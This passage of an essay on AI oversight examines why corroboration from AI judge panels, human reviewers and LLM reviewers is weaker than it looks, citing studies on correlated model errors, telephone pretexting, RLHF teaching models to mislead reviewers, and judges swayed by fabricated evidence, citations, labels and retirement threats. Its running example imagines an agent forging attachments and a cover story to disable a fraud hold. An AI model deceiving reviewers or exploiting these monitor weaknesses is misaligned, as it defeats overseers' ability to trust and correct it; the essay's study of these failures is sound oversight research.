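One chemist added more to the case than another handwriting expert could have. This is an example of what philosophers of science call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish two kinds of diversity. Sources can be diverse in their reliability, meaning that the reasons one might be wrong mostly don't apply to the other. They can also be diverse in what they test, meaning that they report on different consequences of the hypothesis.

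Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* shows that two positive results from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one positive result from each of two independent instruments. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability *r*, or a randomiser that gives a positive result with probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true. The single instrument gives stronger confirmation whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is more than ½.

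If each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives positive results at random 10% of the time, then two positive results from the same instrument have a likelihood ratio of 26 for the hypothesis being tested. One positive result from each of two instruments gives a combined ratio of about 12. An unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only 1% of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the instrument works, and here that benefit outweighs the loss of independence.

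In their model, a second positive result can also lower the probability of a hypothesis. This can happen when an instrument that is probably a randomiser with a high rate of positive results confirms first one weak consequence of the hypothesis and then another. The second result is mainly evidence that the instrument responds positively to everything.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects to treating unreliable sources as random, because some are systematically biased and give the same answer every time. If 10% of the unreliable instruments in the example are always positive and the rest always negative, a repeat from the same instrument adds nothing and the ratio stays at 3.5. Two separate instruments still reach about 12, so varied sources again provide more support. Someone who fabricates confirmations is a biased source in this sense,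 so Claveau's model is the better guide to review. In his model, variety can still fail to help when independence comes in degrees, but only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

Claveau and Grenier then show that even when sources are probably reliable, having them test different things can fail to help. For example, suppose that half of authorised repairs have a work order, half independently have an entry in the on-call diary, and unauthorised commands never have either. A clerk who looks for one of these records reports finding it with probability 0.9 if it exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. If two clerks independently report the same work order, the likelihood ratio in favour of an authorised repair is 41. If one reports a work order and the other a diary entry, it is 25. A real work order would show that the repair was authorised, so it is worth checking one carefully.

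Forgery changes the answer. Suppose 5% of unauthorised commands have a forged work order and, independently, 5% have a forged diary entry. The ratio drops to 8.2 for two reports of the work order and to 12.8 for one report of each record, so checking both records is now better. But if anyone who forges one record also forges the other, the ratio for one report of each drops to 5, which is worse than checking the work order twice. In this example, checking both records protects against forgery only if someone who can forge one can't easily forge the other.

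Philosophers have continued to revise these models. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) measures diversity with entropy and finds that the thesis that more varied evidence gives stronger support holds in many models but not all. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. Coherence has a similar status after the impossibility results.

### Are several AI reviewers several sources?

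Having nine AI reviewers check a request costs a company far less than having nine engineers check it. The case for using several reviewers rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. As Olsson summarises it, if voters are independent and somewhat reliable, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as more voters join. Whether this applies to language models depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

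*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture.

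A Google model and a model from the company Writer appear to share an undisclosed origin. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. A reviewer who chose these two because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing from the second.

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in judges that read free-text answers. They measured the similarity of two models as

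κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

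Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of this was deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. In a separate comparison of 130 models, similarity rose with capability. These are correlations, and the researchers had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

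Neither study measured what happens when a panel votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this with nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, calculated the average correlation *ρ* between the judges' errors, and used a formula from survey sampling to find the effective number of independent votes:

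*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *n* = 9 judges and a correlation of *ρ* = 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member was right 71.8% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates should have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was wrong 37% of the time when any judge dissented.

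People often disagree about these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But that can't fully explain the low effective number of votes, which was also only 2.0 on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a benchmark where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is more definite. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number slightly on the original task, from 2.2 to 1.9. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks, so people also share errors, but less than the judges do.

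Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. Their main panel was five small open-weight models, each given two prompts. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, on 400 RewardBench pairs. These three were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), an e-commerce data-labelling project, applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt.

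| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a gap of only about 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. The average correlation between frontier and open-weight models was much lower,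 at 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the largest number of effective votes.

More effective votes don't always produce better decisions, though. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, while the three frontier models reached 93.3% with less than half as many effective votes because each model was much more accurate. On 300 safety pairs, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members with only 2.6 effective votes. A panel can therefore be worth running, as long as nine approvals aren't counted as nine separate pieces of evidence.

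An average correlation can also hide a weakness that only some of the judges share. Hossain and colleagues simulated such a weakness by taking pairs of responses on which the judges prone to position bias had voted alike, and changing which response counted as correct. After they changed 20% of the pairs, decisions backed by at least three-quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time. Yet the correlation between votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 3.4 to 6.0. A company that monitored only this number would have thought its panel was becoming more independent.

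None of these experiments used forged attachments, and forgery creates a dependence that the correlations don't capture. The text in the experiments contained what the judges needed, so they could have reached different answers from it. A perfect forgery of Dana's note would mislead nine reviewers for the same reason it would mislead one. Even if the reviewers came from nine companies and shared no ordinary errors, all nine approvals would depend on what the forger wrote. A reviewer who phones Dana adds a source, provided the phone number didn't also come from the forger.

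## Cover stories and human reviewers

A reviewer can phone Dana in a few minutes, but will only do so if something about the request seems doubtful. A *cover story*, or *pretext*, is an invented identity or situation that makes a request or action look routine, so that the doubt never arises. The identity and situation explain who is asking and why they are asking now. If the payout attachments are false, the identity is a maintenance agent acting for supplier relations with Dana's approval, and the situation is a faulty check that once stopped all payouts. Together they make the request to switch off the hold until Monday look routine.

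Telephone scams have the same parts, and two experiments have measured how people respond to them.

### Two telephone experiments

Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, recruited students at the University of California, Irvine, and told them all to expect a scam call within three months. Callers then reached 186 of them from a real campus number, posing as the registrar's office, the IT office or the parking office. The 27 scripts, nine for each office, combined three ways of frightening the student or building rapport with three pieces of information to ask for. A call succeeded if the student gave the information. It failed if the student's questions forced the caller too far off the script, so a scammer who was free to improvise might have done better.

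Despite the warning, 58 of the 186 students (31%) gave the caller what they asked for. The registrar story worked on 43.5% of students, the IT story on 35.3%, and the parking story on only 6.0%. Poor fit can explain at most part of the gap. A story about parking fines makes little sense to someone who doesn't drive, and only 62% of the students who got the parking call owned a car or had the use of one. But even if all three students who fell for the parking story were drivers, it would have worked on only about 10% of the drivers who heard it.

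The parking callers also asked for more sensitive information (a driver's licence number, a licence plate or a Social Security number), while the registrar's callers mostly asked for an email or postal address. Harris and colleagues adjusted for this with a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. Compared with the parking story, the odds of success were 3.0 times as high for the registrar story (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.6) and 4.1 times as high for the IT story (1.1 to 15.6). A story that fits its target seems to work better, though the intervals are wide and the three stories also differed in other ways.

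The information requested made a much larger difference.

| Information requested | Calls | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 44 | 75% |
| Postal address | 33 | 52% |
| IP address | 18 | 22% |
| Licence plate | 16 | 19% |
| Driver's licence number | 17 | 0% |
| Social Security number | 58 | 2% |

Callers asked for a Social Security number under all three stories, and only 1 of 58 students gave it. Students gave the other information requested in 57 of 128 cases, or 45%. The high stakes of the request, rather than doubt about the story, protected students. One student was suspicious enough to ask why the caller needed his IP address, but gave it later in the same call.

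The 31% figure overstates the harm because 50 of the 58 successes were email or postal addresses, and anyone can look up a student's email address in the campus directory. The experiment also included no genuine calls. Some of the students who refused may have seen through the story, while others would have refused the real registrar too.

American students know that a Social Security number is worth protecting. A reviewer of the payout request can recognize the risk as easily only if the changed line obviously switches off a fraud control. The attachments make this less obvious by describing the hold as a faulty step that delays payments.

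Since Harris and colleagues warned everyone, their results can't show how much the warning helped. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) compared people who had been warned with people who hadn't. Student callers told 48 academic staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands that their computers were sending out spam. The callers asked them to visit a website, enter their employee number, then download and run a program. They also asked whether the computer had been a bit slow lately, which is true of many computers and would have seemed to confirm the story, and claimed to have helped three other people that morning.

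Some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder that said "Verify all requests". Among the 26 people counted as unwarned, 46% ran the program, compared with 9% of people warned one week earlier and 55% of people warned two weeks earlier. Bullée and colleagues conclude that warnings work only in the short term.

But each warned group had only 11 people, so these percentages represent one person and six people. The paper reports that the one-week group differed significantly from both other groups, based on a chi-squared test, which is unreliable for such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.06 for each comparison, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also counted staff as unwarned if they couldn't recall the warning, and people who remember warnings may be more careful to begin with.

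Warnings could still fade within two weeks, given the California results. Harris and colleagues found almost no difference in success between calls made one to two months after the warning (30%) and those made two to three months after it (32%), but any early fading would have been over by then.

People are also bad at predicting how they will respond. In a summary of his research for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, Bullée describes a survey in which none of the academic researchers questioned in the Netherlands said they would install software after a cold call, although 40% of the staff in the telephone experiment did. A company that asks its reviewers whether such a story would fool them will probably get equally optimistic answers.

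### Why people believe by default

The communication researcher Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie. Without a trigger, it doesn't occur to them that the statement might be false. His favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), comes from psychology experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect this, so their detection rate is close to zero.

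People do better when an experimenter asks them to look for lies, but not by much. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Because they believed the other 53% of lies, their belief in a statement was almost no evidence that it was true (a likelihood ratio of 61/53, or about 1.15).

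Some of the cues people use to judge honesty would favour a language model. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. A fluent, well-organised ticket gives the opposite impression. Coherence-based oversight also depends on what *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* calls a "consistency heuristic", the belief that consistency indicates truth and inconsistency indicates deceit.

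Telling people to be suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine also describes a "probing effect", in which observers who see a person questioned are more likely to believe them but no more accurate. If a colleague has already asked the payout agent two questions and received two confident replies, the next reviewer may be reassured by the exchange without good reason.

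The 54% figure understates what people can do with more time and information. Outside the laboratory, they discover most lies later, from a confession or from evidence that contradicts the lie. Well-chosen questions can also expose a liar. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), Levine advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner, learn about the situation before asking anything, and check whatever details they can. He adds that how plausible a statement seems depends on what the listener already knows. An engineer who knew about the nightly backup would find the payout agent's account of the timeouts much less plausible than one who didn't.

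### When default trust makes sense

Levine once thought that people believed too readily because their thinking was lazy or flawed. He now thinks the habit is sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. A formula that he and Hee Sun Park developed makes the argument precise:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies).

Deception experiments usually present equal numbers of truths and lies, so believing everyone is a poor strategy in them. But if only 1% of statements were lies, someone who believed everything would be right 99% of the time, while people who judged each statement with the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found would be right about 61% of the time. In *When to believe lies*, Levine adds that assessing every piece of incoming information would be an unthinkable burden.

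But the formula counts every error equally, and believing one lie about a fraud control could do far more harm than doubting a hundred honest requests. Levine accepts this, saying that trust is beneficial where most people are honest and being deceived does little harm, and that suspicion is useful where deception is common or especially damaging.

Trusting by default can fail even when lies are rare, because the person or system under review chooses when to lie. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 requests a year and ten of them are dishonest. Someone who believes every request will be right 99.9% of the time. But if all ten are late-Friday requests to weaken a payment control, and only 40 honest requests fit that description, a fifth of such requests are dishonest. A reviewer who trusts one of them because 99.9% of all requests are honest is using the wrong base rate.

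The requester can also avoid the things that trigger suspicion. In the payout case, the ticket supplies an innocent motive, and the log and outage report remove any obvious contradiction. If the requester does this well, the reviewer will be no more suspicious than they would be of an honest request, so their lack of suspicion is only weak evidence that the request is honest.

A record of honesty can make an AI's later lie more effective. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability. In one experiment with 420 students, some then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's since-retired GPT-4.5. For the first four questions, the researchers had the model argue either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it always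 argued against a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%. Half of the groups learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Misled on the fifth, with feedback | Misled on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students didn't learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong. (The difference between 38% and 48% may be due to chance.) Feedback protected them from that assistant, but it also taught them to trust the one that had been right four times, and two-thirds of them then followed it to a wrong answer. An agent that makes hundreds of honest requests before a dishonest one would benefit in the same way. Its record is evidence of how it handles ordinary requests, but only weakly indicates what it would do when it could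 gain by lying.

In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback recognised that the consistently wrong assistant was often wrong. But they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had told the assistant to mislead them. Reviewers who make the same misjudgment might ask the agent to correct a fabricated log instead of checking what else it has fabricated.

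### People judging AI answers

A model can become good at misleading people without anyone telling it to. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. Because asking people about every output would cost too much, developers usually use an automatic score in place of their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared models before and after this training. The models were small and are now long out of date, but the experiment clearly shows what can go wrong.

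Paid reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could test. The training raised their approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the work more correct. Wen and colleagues then looked at cases the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
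|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reviewers tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer testing the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled reviewers far less often.

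The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. In a programming example, the trained model's code passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's code passed 58.3% of the full set, but code from that model often failed the first test a reviewer tried.

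Training for approval thus removed many of the contradictions that usually expose honest mistakes, without making the answers more correct. A reviewer who relies on coherence would find this model's honest mistakes nearly as hard to catch as deliberate lies.

Researchers have more recently measured how much more persuasive a wrong answer becomes when an argument supports it. In the experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues gave some students only a one-line hint that named the wrong answer, with no conversation. The hint persuaded 17% of students to abandon their correct answer, while a conversation persuaded 42%. In a separate experiment, students trusted AI advisers more than human ones, following them 83% of the time compared with 65%.

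People have some resistance to false arguments on subjects they know. Across the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question the student had answered confidently. When the assistant disagreed with the student, it won 84% of these conversations if it was arguing for the truth and 57% if it was arguing for a falsehood. On the questions where students had been least confident, arguing for the truth gave the assistant no advantage. Reviewers are often unsure too, since they tend to look at an explanation most closely when they can't judge the action for themselves.

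Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance.

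| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

One-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, so Palod and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. Each condition also had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Presenting both sides looks promising but needs a larger test. Even with the best likelihood ratio in the table, a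 reviewer's approval would be only weak evidence that the answer was right.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet the AI had written the reasoning texts while working out its answers, and a different model had written the arguments afterwards. A reviewer could make the same mistake by preferring the payout agent's tidy account of last month's outage to the messy logs from that day.

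Recent experiments also suggest that explanations can increase trust without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to its suggestion 73.3% of the time. Bar charts misled experienced users most often, at 59.0%.

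An explanation can also draw attention away from the thing under review. In a small eye-tracking study, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who received an explanation with a proposed rota spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the rota. They accepted about as many proposals as before, and the researchers concluded that the explanation served more as reassurance than as evidence. The same could easily happen to the payout reviewer, who has four attachments to read and one line of configuration to check.

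The results in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) are more encouraging. Participants who assessed claims with an AI's help were much more likely to follow its advice when it was right than when it was wrong. Some said they compared the AI's explanation with the evidence, and that a mismatch helped them see how the system had reasoned. Comparing the two is a good way to catch an AI that has misread genuine evidence. It works much less well in the payout case, where the agent may have written both the outage report and the explanation and, if so, would have had a strong reason to make them match.

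## How AI reviewers weigh fabricated evidence

A language model that reviews the payout request without tools can't phone Dana or query the log store, so it has to base its verdict on the request, the four attachments and whatever it learned in training.

Context can affect that verdict in three ways. The report of last month's outage is evidence, because switching off the hold makes more sense if the outage happened as described. A note that a senior payments engineer wrote the change is a sign of authority. It suggests that someone competent has thought about the change, though it doesn't describe the change itself. A warning that the company will retire the agent if reviewers keep refusing its requests is about the consequences of the verdict, which have no bearing on whether the hold can be switched off safely.

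Researchers have measured all three effects, mostly in separate experiments. The shifts they found are not necessarily all signs of gullibility, because a reviewer must respond to evidence to be useful.

### False evidence for a claim

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much false evidence influences a model's judgments. Its test collection, MISBELIEF, contains 4,800 false claims based on genuine news articles in eight subjects, including health, technology and sport. A third of the claims are plain falsehoods, a third mix accurate and invented details, and the hardest third stay close to the article but subtly distort its conclusion. Each claim comes with invented evidence, such as expert statements, anecdotes and supposed leaks. This evidence reads like good journalism and doesn't contradict well-known facts.

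Wan and colleagues tested seven models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives average ratings for the hardest claims.

| Model | Claim alone | With crude evidence | With polished evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
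| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report that polished evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so a move from 1 to 2 is a 100% rise to a rating that still indicates disbelief. The change in points is clearer. On the hardest claims, ratings rose by an average of 1.6 points, and every model's rating moved from the disbelief half of the scale to the belief half. On the plain falsehoods, GPT-5's rating rose from 1.19 to 2.86, a bigger percentage rise that still left it slightly below the midpoint.

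A single piece of polished evidence raised GPT-5's ratings by 85%, so additional pieces added fairly little. With evidence, GPT-5 rated the hardest sports claims higher (4.08) than the hardest health claims (3.21), perhaps because it knows more about medicine than about any particular match. The evidence, all written by one OpenAI model, also swayed models from Meta and Alibaba, as one might expect if models share many errors.

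False evidence changed the models' advice as well as their ratings. Wan and colleagues asked for advice 800 times, with questions such as whether to get vaccinated. The false evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, often replacing cautious advice with potentially harmful advice.

The crude evidence barely changed any model's judgment, and it made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. So the models can tell poor fabrications from good ones rather than accepting whatever they read. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the polished evidence credible and gave it an average credibility score of 3.79 out of 5. But they rated the evidence, not the claims it supported, so their scores don't show whether it would have swayed people less than it swayed the models.

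Wan and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, because Qwen-turbo's ratings were 23.1% higher with reasoning than without it. They suggest that reasoning models are better at building on the premises they receive, and so favour coherence within the supplied text over what they already know. If so, reasoning would make coherence-based oversight worse. But they compared only one model with and without reasoning. When that model saw the claims alone, reasoning made it slightly more sceptical, so reasoning seems to have made it respond more strongly to evidence in general, which would be an improvement if the evidence were genuine.

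The paper's claim that larger models are more susceptible has weaker support. Qwen2.5-72B ended up with higher ratings than Qwen2.5-32B, but it also started higher. On the hardest claims, its ratings rose by 1.3 points, while the smaller model's rose by 1.8.

### Citations

A citation that names a source without giving its content is a sign of authority. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) studies such citations with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The prompts combine true and false claims with real and made-up citations, each giving an author, a publication and a year. Three small models answered all the prompts, and four others answered a sample of 15,000. Another model judged whether each answer was factually sound.

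Fake citations increased errors most when they accompanied true claims rather than false ones. Across the seven models, error rates on true claims rose by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32.1% to 47.1%, while DeepSeek V3.2's rose only from 13.0% to 16.3%.

Fake citations made three models more accurate on false claims. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate fell by 6.5 points, Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 13.9 points, and GPT-5.4 mini's also fell. These models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim, true or false, that came with a fake citation. Levine reports that suspicion has a similar effect on people. The error rates of the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini on false claims rose by up to 4.6 points.

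So "citation bias" covers at least two different reactions. Attaching an invented reference to a false claim would have helped the claim with some models and hurt it with others.

Fabrication may not be the main cause of the errors on true claims, because real citations also increased them in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Many of the citations, real and fake, came from the wrong field. All the real citations for general knowledge claims came from other subjects, because those claims were taken from Wikipedia and had no academic references. Some models may therefore have reacted to an obvious mismatch between claim and source. It is reasonable to notice such a mismatch, but it does not justify denying a true claim.

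The prestige of the publication had almost no effect on error rates, which differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points between the four levels of prestige, in no consistent order. The position and wording of the citation mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points. Opening a sentence with "According to" and the source was one of the two most harmful formats in five models, while giving only a name and year was the least harmful in six. A reviewer estimating a source's reliability would have done roughly the reverse, responding to the publication and ignoring the phrasing.

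### Labels and comments

In other experiments, researchers tell the judge who wrote an answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts, using 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels and asked again. With the explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 points. Dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 produced a shift of 30 points toward the one dated 2025.

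Each judge also had to give a short reason for its choice. The reasons were about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and neither judge ever mentioned a label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. All six judges preferred texts labelled as human-written to texts labelled as machine-written. The table gives the results for stories.

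| Judge | Shift towards the "human" label (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% |

The full ranking in both papers is expert, human, machine, then unknown source, but only GPT-4o's judgments of explanatory answers support ranking experts first. Each comparison uses 100 pairs, so the smallest shifts could be due to chance.

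Judges sometimes mentioned other labels. With explanatory answers, Qwen3 mentioned the date labels in 57% of its reasons and Gemma in 46%, yet their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points. Both also mentioned labels giving the author's ethnicity, in 46% and 25% of their reasons, although those labels barely changed their choices. A judge's stated reasons therefore don't reliably show what influenced it, whether or not they mention the label.

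This is a problem for oversight even when relying on the label is reasonable. Someone auditing the payout review might read that the change was "clear and well justified" and see no need to ask whether a senior engineer really wrote it. If the reviewer's stated reason had mentioned the engineer, the auditor would have known what to check.

Code review is a closer parallel to the payout case. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 short programs in five languages, half of them correct, and asked whether each program did its task. They then added comments that did not change how the programs ran. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs.

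| Comment added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 73.9% |
| The code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% | 71.6% |
| An expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% | 72.7% |
| A beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| A false description of the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 71.5% |

A comment that merely declared the code correct raised the share of wrong programs GPT-4o accepted by 12 percentage points. A comment claiming expert authorship had a much smaller effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any row, because the comments mostly made GPT-4o more or less willing to approve programs, so gains on correct programs offset losses on wrong ones, or vice versa. A company that tracked only its reviewer's accuracy would have missed most of this. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding didn't solve the problem.

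The last row also shows that false context can get good work rejected. Similarly, when Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong source document, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An attacker could exploit this to block an urgent security fix as easily as they could exploit misplaced trust.

### Consequences of the verdict

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges whether 1,520 responses were safe. The responses ranged from helpful and harmless to plainly dangerous. Each judge saw every response four times, with its wording unchanged, once with neutral instructions and three times with a notice about what the scores were for. One notice said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently withdrawn, and the third that models with high scores would be released to millions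 of users. This produced 18,240 judgments.

The judges usually became more lenient. In the largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses under neutral instructions and 23.3% when the notice mentioned millions of users.

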